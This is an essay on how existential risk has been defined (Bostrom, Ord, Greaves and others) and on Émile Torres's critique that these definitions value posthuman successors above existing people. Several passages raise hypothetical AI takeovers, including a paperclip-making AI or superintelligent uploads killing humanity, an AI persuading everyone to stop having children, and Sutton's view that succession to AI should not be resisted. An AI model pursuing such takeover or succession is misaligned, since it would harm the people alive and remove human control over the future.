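# Torres's critique of defining existential risk as lost potential

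## How existential risk has been defined

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that would ruin humanity's whole future. Human extinction is the standard example, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in this sense in 2002, defined it more broadly from the start. On his account, a civilisation that survives but forever loses most of what it might have become has also suffered an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that this broader meaning puts hypothetical posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans, but with capacities far beyond ours, ahead of the people who exist. Whether that criticism is fair depends a good deal on which definition is used. Bostrom has published two, and other philosophers have since proposed more.

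### Bostrom's 2002 definition

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) began by classifying risks by scope and intensity. A risk is personal if it threatens one person, local if it threatens a locality or group, and global if it threatens all of humankind. It is endurable if the victims can recover and terminal if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

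Bostrom calls an outcome "terminal" if it kills people or permanently takes away most of "their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". For a single person, his examples include a lifetime prison sentence. Extending this to everybody, he defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that fell after ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover.

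Potential for what, though? Most of the answer is in the four classes into which Bostrom divides existential risks:

- Bangs. Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. Nuclear war and an engineered virus are among the candidates.
- Crunches. Human life goes on in some form, but something permanently thwarts "the potential of humankind to develop into posthumanity".
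- Shrieks. Humanity does become posthuman, but attains only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". A single uploaded mind that outgrew everybody else and remade the world to suit itself would be a shriek.
- Whimpers. A posthuman civilisation arises, then drifts slowly and irrevocably to a point where the things we value have gone, or nearly gone.

Bostrom defines every class of existential risk except the bang in relation to posthumanity. In a note, he explains the word as a society of "technologically highly enhanced beings" that we might one day be able to become, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives.

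The crunch matters most for Torres's complaint. Some of Bostrom's examples would be disasters on anybody's view, such as a collapse after which survivors live at a primitive level permanently because their ancestors burned the easily accessible coal and oil. Another is a religious or ecological world government that uses surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress for ever. But the list also includes "technological arrest", in which the engineering turns out to be too hard and we never reach the posthuman world. That could happen without anyone dying early or doing anything wrong. Bostrom accepts that, given his definition, failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology our chances of avoiding one are "nil". He makes the same assumption when estimating the odds. On his method, the chance of success is one minus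 the summed probabilities of the various disasters, where success means creating a posthuman world.

Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. This limits how much practical weight the class carried in 2002, but the class still includes the same scenarios.

Bostrom saw at once that shrieks raise a different difficulty, because nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Suppose a posthuman world is desirable largely because the people alive today get to live in it. Then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would count as a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead by then (barring a breakthrough in life extension or mass freezing of the dead). The 150,000 deaths that occur each day would be part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom called this a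 "profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is good and for whom, but did not pursue it further.

### Technological maturity and the 2013 definition

A decade later, the four classes were no longer defined by reference to the posthuman. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012; published in *Global Policy* in 2013) gives the definition that most people now cite. An existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A review of the field, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), still uses this definition.

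The new reference point is technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Each class now describes a way of failing to reach maturity or wasting it. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, which is what "premature" means. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", and in subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently loses them.

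Permanent stagnation is the old crunch category, but defined by failure to reach technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Maturity depends on what a civilisation can do, whereas posthumanity depends on what its members are, so ordinary humans could in principle have mature technology. The class is still very wide. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared the various definitions, reports that one subclass is "plateauing", in which progress levels off perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. A world that stayed peaceful and a little richer than ours for ever would fit that description.

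A pleasant plateau on one planet can be called a catastrophe because it is close to nothing compared with Bostrom's estimates of how large the future could be. If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for another billion years, there is room for about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. If civilisation spreads through the reachable universe, Bostrom's lower estimate is 10<sup>34</sup> years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers, the estimate becomes 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience. Even with the smallest of these figures, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected gain of 10<sup>8</sup> (100 million) lives.

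The arithmetic assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Bostrom states these assumptions and describes them as a simplification. They are a simple form of the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total, whoever has it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If trillions of happy people never come into existence, that is an enormous loss on the total view, but on a person-affecting view their absence is worse for nobody.

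The scope of the definition also matters in practice, because Bostrom bases a rule of thumb on it. The rule, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not present it as an absolute principle, but anyone who follows it will treat preventing permanent stagnation as a top priority, along with preventing extinction.

### Two tyrannies and a change of definition

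Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed the next revision in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were responding to a narrower worry about exactly when an existential catastrophe happens.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord start with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event which ends the existence of our descendants. In their counterexample, Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and everyone dies. On the extinction-only definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage was done long before, because once the regime had left humanity no way out, something was going to kill everyone eventually. Cotton-Barratt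 and Ord want to say that the catastrophe was the takeover, and Bostrom's definition allows this, because the takeover is what permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

Example B differs only in that humanity has a slight chance of one day escaping after the regime takes over. Bostrom's wording does not settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If we say it isn't, we exclude an event we have the same reasons to avoid as the original takeover. If we say it is and humanity then escapes, we have to admit that the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that the problem arises because potential isn't binary, and the takeover greatly reduces it without eliminating it.

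So they propose to count as an existential catastrophe any event that wipes out "a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. They give no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Let humanity's future before the takeover be worth 100, and let a future spent wholly under the regime be worth 0. The regime takes power, leaving a 1 in 20 chance of full recovery. Expected value is now

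(1/20 × 100) + (19/20 × 0) = 5.

The takeover destroys 95 per cent of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens. If the regime then removes the last chance of escape, expected value drops from 5 to 0. That is a second existential catastrophe because it destroys all the remaining expected value, even though the absolute loss is only 5. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The escape is a separate event, and the takeover still counts as a catastrophe.

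A "large fraction" could defensibly mean 50 per cent or 90 per cent, and the choice can affect which events count as existential catastrophes. If the chance of escaping the takeover were 1 in 5, the loss of expected value would be 80 per cent, which meets the 50 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one.

Another difference from Bostrom may matter more here. Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that his definition compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. Their definition compares the world after an event with the world before it. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they find it more natural to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe lasting billions of lifeless years. Technological arrest seems closer to a missed eucatastrophe in the same way.

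### Potential, and who "humanity" is

In *The Precipice*, written for a general readership, Ord (2020) drops the expected-value wording and defines existential risks as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This is the shortest of the definitions and deliberately one of the vaguest. Ord sorts the catastrophes by the kind of world we end up stuck in: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one with civilisation intact but in a terrible form, "with little or no value". The loss need not be total, so a permanent collapse that left some remote chance of recovery would still count, which settles Example B by stipulation. Ord would also include an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which can be catastrophic even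 if the child does not suffer today.

"Humanity" has a technical meaning in this definition. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes alongside Bostrom's, Ord explains that the word is not meant to exclude the value of animals, the environment or successors to *Homo sapiens*, and that it also includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. He gives humans a special place because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. Bostrom argues more bluntly that there is no reason to suppose that the biological species coincides with what we have reason to value, so if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe".

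In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the fullest argument for defining existential catastrophe without reference to the human species. Greaves begins with the definition most people would try first, the extinction of humanity, and finds two faults in it. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. Second, human extinction is so much worse than that of other species, from an impartial point of view, because humans combine a high capacity for well-being with the intelligence to build technology, raise living standards and perhaps settle other planets. A successor with both properties would therefore preserve what mattered, whether it evolved from us, was genetically engineered or ran on silicon. In a footnote, Greaves even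 allows that a takeover by machines that feel nothing need not be a catastrophe if those machines went on to create many other beings with good lives.

Greaves's argument is about what would be catastrophic "from an impartial point of view." Somebody who cares about human beings in particular, as people care about their own families, therefore has no reason yet to accept the conclusion, and Greaves does not claim otherwise.

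Defining humanity without reference to the species makes the term less clear. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, shows that philosophers' use of the word has moved far from the dictionary definition, which is all living human beings. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that strips everyone of the ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, yet many people would say that humanity has not. Cases like this easily lead to the idea that humanity consists of certain abilities and achievements, and then, as Finneron-Burns points out, humanity could continue with no humans in it. On this account, many writers build their reasons for valuing humanity into the definition of the word. That is not necessarily a mistake, but it means that two people can agree to "save humanity" and have different beings in mind.

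Greaves's other main target is "potential", which could be read in three ways. It could mean the value of the best future still possible. In the worked example, that value stays at 100 under the tyranny as long as there is any chance of escape, however small, so the takeover destroys no potential. (Strictly, Greaves adds, nothing ever becomes impossible, because a freak quantum fluctuation could restore even an extinct humanity.) It could also mean the value we should expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because we do not expect humanity to do that, so this reading leaves them out. The remaining reading is expected value, which weighs the better and worse futures by their probabilities. Greaves says that the argument is not conclusive. It is still persuasive, and it makes the choice between Bostrom's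 vocabulary and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's mostly a matter of convenience, provided everyone reads "potential" as expected value.

Expected value depends on probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, but Greaves prefers those that the available evidence supports. This creates a problem when people learn of a catastrophe only after it has happened. Suppose a dictatorship conquers the world and only its inner circle knows that the conquest is irreversible. The public reasonably stays hopeful until the truth comes out. Expected value, recalculated on the new evidence, then collapses, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe, though surely the catastrophe was the conquest. Greaves's solution is to consider only what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence for. The discovery doesn't cause the regime to be permanent, so it no longer counts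 as a catastrophe.

Greaves also restores the requirement of permanence, for a reason unrelated to Example B. In one hypothetical case, a sadist creates more tortured people this century than the expected number of people who will live after 2200, then dies, and things return to normal. The loss of value could match that of extinction, but it would be temporary, and Greaves prefers to exclude such an unrealistic case. Greaves therefore settles on defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Permanent here means that prospects are worse across the whole of the future, not that recovery is impossible.

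Torres objects to what counts as value in these definitions, and the revisions, which addressed probability and permanence, left that as it was in Bostrom's 2002 definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, just as "desirable" did for Bostrom. Greaves uses premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe has to be, and warns that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. That follows quite naturally on the total view, but it is less clear what a person-affecting view implies.

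Whether the crunch counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how value is measured. If humanity has a 1 in 20 chance of a posthuman future worth 100, and will otherwise live on much as it does now in a civilisation worth 40, expected value is 43. If the posthuman future becomes unreachable, expected value falls to 40, a loss of 7 per cent, which is not an existential catastrophe on any sensible threshold. Bostrom's arithmetic instead measures value by the number of good lives. If the posthuman future is then worth a million and the ordinary human one 1, the same event destroys 99.998 per cent of expected value. The expected-value definition does not settle which pair of figures is right.

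## Torres's case against the definition

Torres began as a contributor to the field. In 2015 they published a post on how to repair Bostrom's 2002 definition, and in 2017 an introduction to existential risks. According to Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, they then spent several months of 2019 as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By 2023 they rejected the premises behind the definition, above all the total view and transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond human nature.

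In an early post, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) asked whose survival a definition should protect and offered two awkward cases. In one, an existential risk is defined as a risk that *Homo sapiens* will die out. Over millions of years, natural selection might turn us into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species, and *Homo sapiens* would then be gone. By that definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, though Torres thought it looked "positively desirable". They called this the Problem of Good Extinction.

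Bostrom's definition handles that case well but faces the Problem of Bad Extinction. In one scenario, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a supercomputer. The mind copies itself, the copies make themselves superintelligent, and their beliefs lead them to destroy humanity. They then colonise the cosmos and flourish. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fulfilled its potential, as transhumanists understand it. By Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though he clearly wants to count such a takeover as one.

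Torres tentatively suggested fixing the definition so that it protects "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This gets both cases right, but only by letting "us" decide which successors are acceptable. In 2015 Torres was happy to accept a successor species if it was a desirable one to become.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, a history of the idea from the Presocratics onwards, distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction. Three of them carry the argument of an essay for Salon, *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023):

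- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever, as the dodo did.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have.

Final extinction always involves terminal extinction, but terminal extinction can occur without final extinction. In one of Torres's scenarios, genetic engineering produces a new posthuman species within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out.

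In the usual example of normative extinction, our successors lack consciousness. Torres asks us to imagine a world exactly like ours, in which people go to work, write poetry and support football teams, but nobody has any experiences. Many of the thinkers Torres criticises would say that such a world has no value, so replacing ourselves with unconscious machines would be as bad as leaving no successors. Another case would be an AI that killed us all and spent eternity making paperclips, since it would be a successor without value.

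On Torres's reading, Bostrom's definition sorts the possibilities like this:

| What happens | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Normative extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A paperclip-making AI kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flourishing posthumans replace us | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flourishing posthumans live alongside us | No | No | No | No |
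| We survive, but can never become posthuman | No | No | No | Yes |

Torres's main complaint is that, under Bostrom's definition, our species can vanish without an existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe can happen while our species survives. This follows quite directly from Bostrom's wording, which has one clause about the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and another about the destruction of its potential. The asteroid destroys both. The paperclip-maker is itself intelligent and from Earth, as Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, so it counts as a catastrophe only under the clause about potential. If happy, conscious successors replaced us, neither clause would apply, and our extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe.

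Definitions that count our successors as human, such as one by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, have a similar effect. Torres observes that if descendants with at least our moral status killed all eight billion of us, "human extinction" in this sense would not have occurred, and the event would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone). So two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one wants to preserve our species and the other is working to replace it.

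Torres accepts that we might still call the killing a horrible catastrophe. This is an important concession, because leaving an event out of the category of existential catastrophes doesn't make it harmless or welcome. In the Salon essay, though, Torres says that the end of our species, given suitable successors, would be "a cause for rejoicing" for adherents of TESCREAL. This is the acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for transhumanism, longtermism and five related movements. (Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.)

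No definition of existential risk implies rejoicing at humanity's replacement, so Torres has to turn to individuals for examples. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that "we should engineer our extinction" so that artificial creatures with better lives could have the planet's resources. The roboticist Hans Moravec described himself as cheerfully concluding that the human race was in its last century, and suggested ways to help the process along. Both men favour replacement, but their views cannot show that everyone who uses Bostrom's definition agrees with them.

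### Three claims about posthumans and future people

Torres relies mainly on two passages to show that Bostrom and Ord want more than survival. Bostrom writes that "the permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Ord writes in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy", giving up most of our potential. He adds that reaching that potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today".

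Torres takes Bostrom's remark to mean that failing to create a new posthuman species would be "an enormous moral tragedy". That is stronger than Bostrom's sentence, which is about losing the option for ever and is qualified with "may". Torres's reading has better support in Bostrom's 2002 paper, where even a blameless failure to reach posthumanity counted as a crunch.

The essays tend to run together three claims:

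1. Failing to become posthuman is an existential catastrophe.
2. The end of *Homo sapiens* is not an existential catastrophe if the right successors follow.
3. Possible future people outweigh the people who exist now.

The claim about failing to become posthuman depends on what we mean by "potential". As Torres noted in 2015, a transhumanist may think that our potential lies in ever greater intelligence and productivity, but an anarcho-primitivist may think that we would fulfil it by going back to hunting and gathering. Torres argued that no "facts of the matter" could settle this. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) support the criticism from within the study of existential risk. They argue that the dominant approach defines such risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share.

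This seems to me the strongest part of the case, though it doesn't show that the transhumanist is wrong about what would be good. It also counts against Torres's own early attempt to fix the definition, which relied on what "we" care about without saying who "we" are.

The claim about successors is independent of this. Someone who hopes that everyone now alive will be enhanced and live for thousands of years could regard both a permanent ban on enhancement and our replacement by machines as catastrophes. Someone else might be content for humans to stay as they are, but also think that nothing important would be lost if equally wise and happy beings eventually took our place.

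You also don't have to be a utilitarian to accept successors. In *La dictadura del futuro*, the philosopher Mantella (2026) shares Torres's person-affecting ethics and warns of a "dictatorship of the future". But Mantella agrees with Bostrom on this point, and suspects that most people in the Western world would care very little about leaving the species behind if they kept their ability to feel, think, speak and judge.

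These two claims are about which events count as existential catastrophes. Accepting Bostrom's definition does not commit you to the further claim that future people outweigh present people. You could agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but think it terrible only because of what it would do to the people alive at the time.

To get to the outweighing claim, you need two further premises. One is the total view, or something close to it. The other is expected-value reasoning, so that a small chance of preventing a vast loss can be worth more than the certainty of preventing a smaller one. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) takes the size of the possible loss from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If humanity survives for another ten million years, Sagan calculated, there could be 500 trillion more people. (This assumes a constant population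 and lifetimes of 100 years, so it amounts to 100,000 successive populations of five billion.)

Now suppose that one project would reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million, while another would certainly save 100 million people alive today. If all 500 trillion future lives count, the first project is worth

500 trillion × 1/1,000,000 = 500 million lives,

and it wins. If we count only the eight billion people who already exist, the same reduction in risk is worth

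8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 lives,

and it loses by an enormous margin. The definition of extinction is the same in both calculations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the open question vivid. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself*, asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving 8 billion lives, 80 billion over the next ten generations, or 625 quadrillion.

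Torres's charge that hypothetical people come ahead of actual ones is strongest on the question of whose lives to save. Torres cites the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued that, all else being equal, we should prioritise saving lives in rich countries over poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future. Torres also warns that the same reasoning could justify taking money away from treating the sick in poor countries. Anyone who finds this repugnant has a reason to question the total view, the use of expected value, or Beckstead's assumption about who can best protect the future, but changing the definition of existential risk would leave all three in place.

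### Going extinct and being extinct

The dispute over the definition reflects a deeper disagreement about why extinction would be bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short. On an equivalence view, nothing else would make it bad. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct can also be bad because of what would never exist afterwards.

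An example from Derek Parfit illustrates the disagreement. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the total war destroys the whole future. With a population of eight billion, the two wars differ by 80 million deaths. An equivalence theorist who counts only deaths will say that these are as bad as any other 80 million deaths. A follower of Parfit will add the value of the lost future. If that future would have held Sagan's 500 trillion people, the lives that never happen outnumber the eight billion deaths in the total war by 62,500 to one.

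One argument for the equivalence view is that nobody would be around to suffer from humanity's absence, so Being Extinct harms nobody and cannot be bad. This assumes a person-affecting view, which a defender of the total view rejects. Many people also have the opposing intuition that extinction is special. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people are going to die, many of them horribly and before their time, even if humanity doesn't go extinct. Deaths alone therefore don't seem to explain this intuition. The difference appears to be that in the ordinary case others will survive the dead.

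Voluntary extinction is a cleaner test because it involves no violent deaths. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. If nobody was coerced and nobody suffered, an equivalence theorist has no objection. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

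Rejecting the total view doesn't commit anyone to an equivalence view, because you can hold a further-loss view without adding up happiness as Sidgwick did. Hans Jonas thought that human beings are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility, so morality itself would disappear with us. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Extinction would end friendship, dancing and jokes, and we can mourn that without thinking the universe should contain as many happy people as possible.

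Torres describes themselves as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", but they still think a catastrophe that killed more than eight billion people would be unimaginably terrible, and they support measures to prevent one. It might also involve a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people who knew that humanity was ending could not take comfort in the thought that others would live on. Torres calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". It gives an equivalence theorist some reason to treat the last 80 million deaths in Parfit's example as worse than the others, without counting unborn people.

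In a footnote, Torres expresses some sympathy with arguments that Being Extinct would be *better* than continuing to exist, but does not accept that conclusion. They are also sympathetic to some further-loss views, including one they call "humanism". Mantella notes that in *Human Extinction*, Torres admits it would be a pity for humanity to die out before completing the scientific picture of reality, but treats this as a non-moral preference.

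If extinction is bad only because of the dying, then a gradual and wholly voluntary replacement of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad, and Bostrom's definition is right to leave it out. Torres therefore needs another reason to defend the species. That reason could be their humanism, though this is itself a further-loss view, or it could be a prediction that the real replacement would be neither gradual nor voluntary.

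### Replacement in the Truthdig essays

Torres develops both answers in essays for the news site Truthdig. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, from April 2024, attacks the use of the word "humanity" to cover posthuman descendants. Elon Musk had described a battle between "extinctionists" and "humanists" and counted himself among the humanists. Torres replies that Musk, whose company Neuralink aims to merge brains with AI, objects only to the wrong kind of replacement for humanity. Real humanists, Torres argues, oppose any posthuman being that would replace or marginalise our species "within the next few centuries or millennia".

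That time limit makes Torres's humanism more moderate than a demand that *Homo sapiens* last for ever, and it leaves room for the slow evolution that Torres found desirable in 2015. But it also means that Torres's dispute with Bostrom is partly about when and how we might give way to successors.

The 2024 essay also makes consent central. Most philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who want humanity to end insist that its extinction be voluntary. Torres argues that accelerationists, who want to build superintelligent machines as fast as possible, hold a view compatible with a violent takeover. An equivalence theorist can object to such a takeover without any special attachment to the species.

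In April 2025, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* added a distinction between predicting a digital future and wanting one. Torres thinks that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley believes digital beings will inevitably displace biological ones, and that many also think this should happen. The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds both views, saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist succession". A more complicated example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI safety, who said he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and were having fun, but added that we do not face that trade-off now. Torres concludes that the ideology itself belongs on the list of existential threats, alongside thermonuclear war. By then Torres was using "existential" to mean dangerous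 to the species, a meaning that Bostrom's definition doesn't give it.

Torres makes the charge most carefully in *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, from June 2025. Torres distinguishes people who want final extinction, such as those who would end all life to end all suffering, from people who want terminal extinction once we have successors. Torres concedes that many of their targets want neither. Ord, for example, never says that our species should die out after posthumans arrive. Torres instead accuses such writers of "extinction neutralism", the attitude that once posthumans exist, it doesn't matter whether *Homo sapiens* survives.

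Torres argues that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". Posthumans in control would have little reason to keep us, since we would be using resources they could put to better use. Some "legacy humans" might remain as pets or in something like a zoo, but Torres expects that we would almost certainly die out.

This is a forecast about how powerful posthumans would behave, and a definition cannot support it. If posthumans respected the interests of weaker beings, neutralism and pro-extinctionism would lead to very different worlds. The forecast also assumes that we and the posthumans would be separate groups, although Ord writes of "us being transformed". Torres (2025) has an answer for at least one kind of transformation, arguing in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that uploading your mind to a computer would not take *you* there.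 A program can be copied, but one person cannot be in France and China at the same time, or both alive and dead, so the upload must be somebody else. If that is right, a humanity that uploaded itself would have died and left successors, even if everyone had volunteered. The argument is much weaker for gradual biological enhancement, where the same living person might continue throughout.

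## Replies in defence of the definition

Torres made this case well before *Human Extinction* appeared, and the most detailed replies also predate the book. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, answered a mini-book by Torres. Belfield conceded that many of its criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but thought that later writers, above all Ord, had dropped the assumptions that prompted them. Balwit (2021), in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, conceded much less. She worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and was replying to two magazine essays that she thought had misdescribed the view. Torres (2022), in *A Harmful Idea*, then answered roughly the first half of her post almost line by line.

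### Missing lives

Balwit's main complaint is that Torres treats "potential" as something abstract. She says it means the billions of people who would never exist. If everyone on Earth discovered they were sterile, many would suffer because they wanted children. But Balwit thinks there would also be "some additional badness", because nobody would be left to listen to music, laugh at a joke or see the beauty of nature.

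Torres disagrees, giving the example of Jack, who might have been born two decades ago but never will be, because the egg and sperm that would have produced him no longer exist. Nobody mourns Jack, and he isn't missing anything, because he doesn't exist. Torres thinks the same is true of a billion people like Jack, whom they call "non-persons" and consider as abstract as anything could be.

The sterility example can't settle this, because an equivalence theorist denies the additional badness. Balwit assumes a further-loss view. One sympathetic reader who didn't share that view commented under her post, suggesting that she present it as her own opinion.

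Even for someone who shares Balwit's reaction, her example supports less than she needs. It begins with billions of missing people but ends with a world that has nobody in it. If a few thousand families turned out to be fertile after all, and humanity carried on as a small population, there would always be someone to laugh at the jokes, though most of the people who might have lived would still be missing. Someone who finds universal sterility tragic but this outcome tolerable cares more about humanity continuing than about its size.

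According to Finneron-Burns, the philosopher Johann Frick thinks you can cherish and protect something without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than the Great Sphinx. We can preserve the Sphinx without building another, but people die, so humanity survives only if some of them keep having children, just as a forest survives only if somebody keeps planting trees. This gives us a reason to have some children, but not to fill the galaxy with them.

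In a footnote, Balwit gives another example, asking whether we should ignore an asteroid that was going to destroy us in 200 years because its victims are merely potential. Clearly we shouldn't, but an equivalence theorist can also object to ignoring it, since these victims will exist and the asteroid will kill them. Torres insists on this distinction between harming people who will exist and failing to create people. For Torres, saying that whoever is alive in 5,000 years shouldn't have to deal with our nuclear waste is very different from saying that 10<sup>45</sup> digital people must come into existence.

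Torres's best argument against treating killing people and preventing their births alike uses two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in exactly 1,000 years. Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million people from being born on that date. On the total view, the two acts are equally bad because the same amount of well-being is lost, so if we may torture Joey to stop the bomb, we may also torture Suzy to stop her technology. Torres thinks that torturing Joey might be permissible under idealised conditions, but that torturing Suzy never could be.

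Most people will probably agree about Suzy. But the cases show only that killing people is much worse than failing to create them, which could still be somewhat bad. Balwit, who says she is not a utilitarian, can consistently add that Joey wrongs somebody and Suzy doesn't. She could then keep her claim about additional badness, but she would have to give up the equal weighting of possible and actual lives on which Bostrom's enormous numbers depend.

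Torres's position faces the non-identity problem. A large change in policy affects who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people living beside our nuclear waste in 5,000 years might never have existed if we had stored it properly. If their lives are worth living, our carelessness isn't worse for anyone who would have existed anyway, and a simple person-affecting view gives no reason to condemn it. Torres acknowledges that such views have problems but doesn't explain how to solve this one.

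### Keeping the choice open

Torres quotes Bostrom on the "permanent foreclosure" of transforming human nature and Ord on "forever preserving humanity as it is now". Balwit stresses the words "permanent" and "forever". On her reading, the catastrophe is that one generation takes the decision away from all the others, not that humans stay human. She adds that longtermists agree much more about what to avoid than about what to aim for. Some would be happy with a billion years of peaceful, prosperous life on Earth, in ordinary bodies.

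Belfield makes a similar argument using Ord's proposal for a long reflection. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a state of minimal existential risk, and then take as long as it needed to work out what to do with its future. Supporters want to put off transhumanist enhancement and any substantial settlement of space until the reflection is finished. If humanity then decided never to become posthuman and never to leave Earth, longtermists would not necessarily say that it had destroyed its potential. Belfield calls this "simply one choice as to how to spend that potential".

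This reply answers well the claim that longtermists must want to hurry us into posthumanity, since the long reflection would postpone the transition Torres fears. It is a much weaker defence of Bostrom's definition, because his category of permanent stagnation makes no exception for people who freely choose never to reach technological maturity.

Torres gives the example of people living great lives with roughly our technology for the next 800 million years, then dying with dignity as the oceans evaporate. Bostrom's definition puts this in the same category as a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve, which Torres calls "outrageous". Two events in the same category needn't be equally bad, but Bostrom's maxipok rule covers everything in the category, so what it includes matters a great deal.

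A defender could point out that people with mature technology needn't use it. They could go on living in villages, never enhance anyone, and still keep every option open. This is true, but it doesn't help people who would rather not have that much power.

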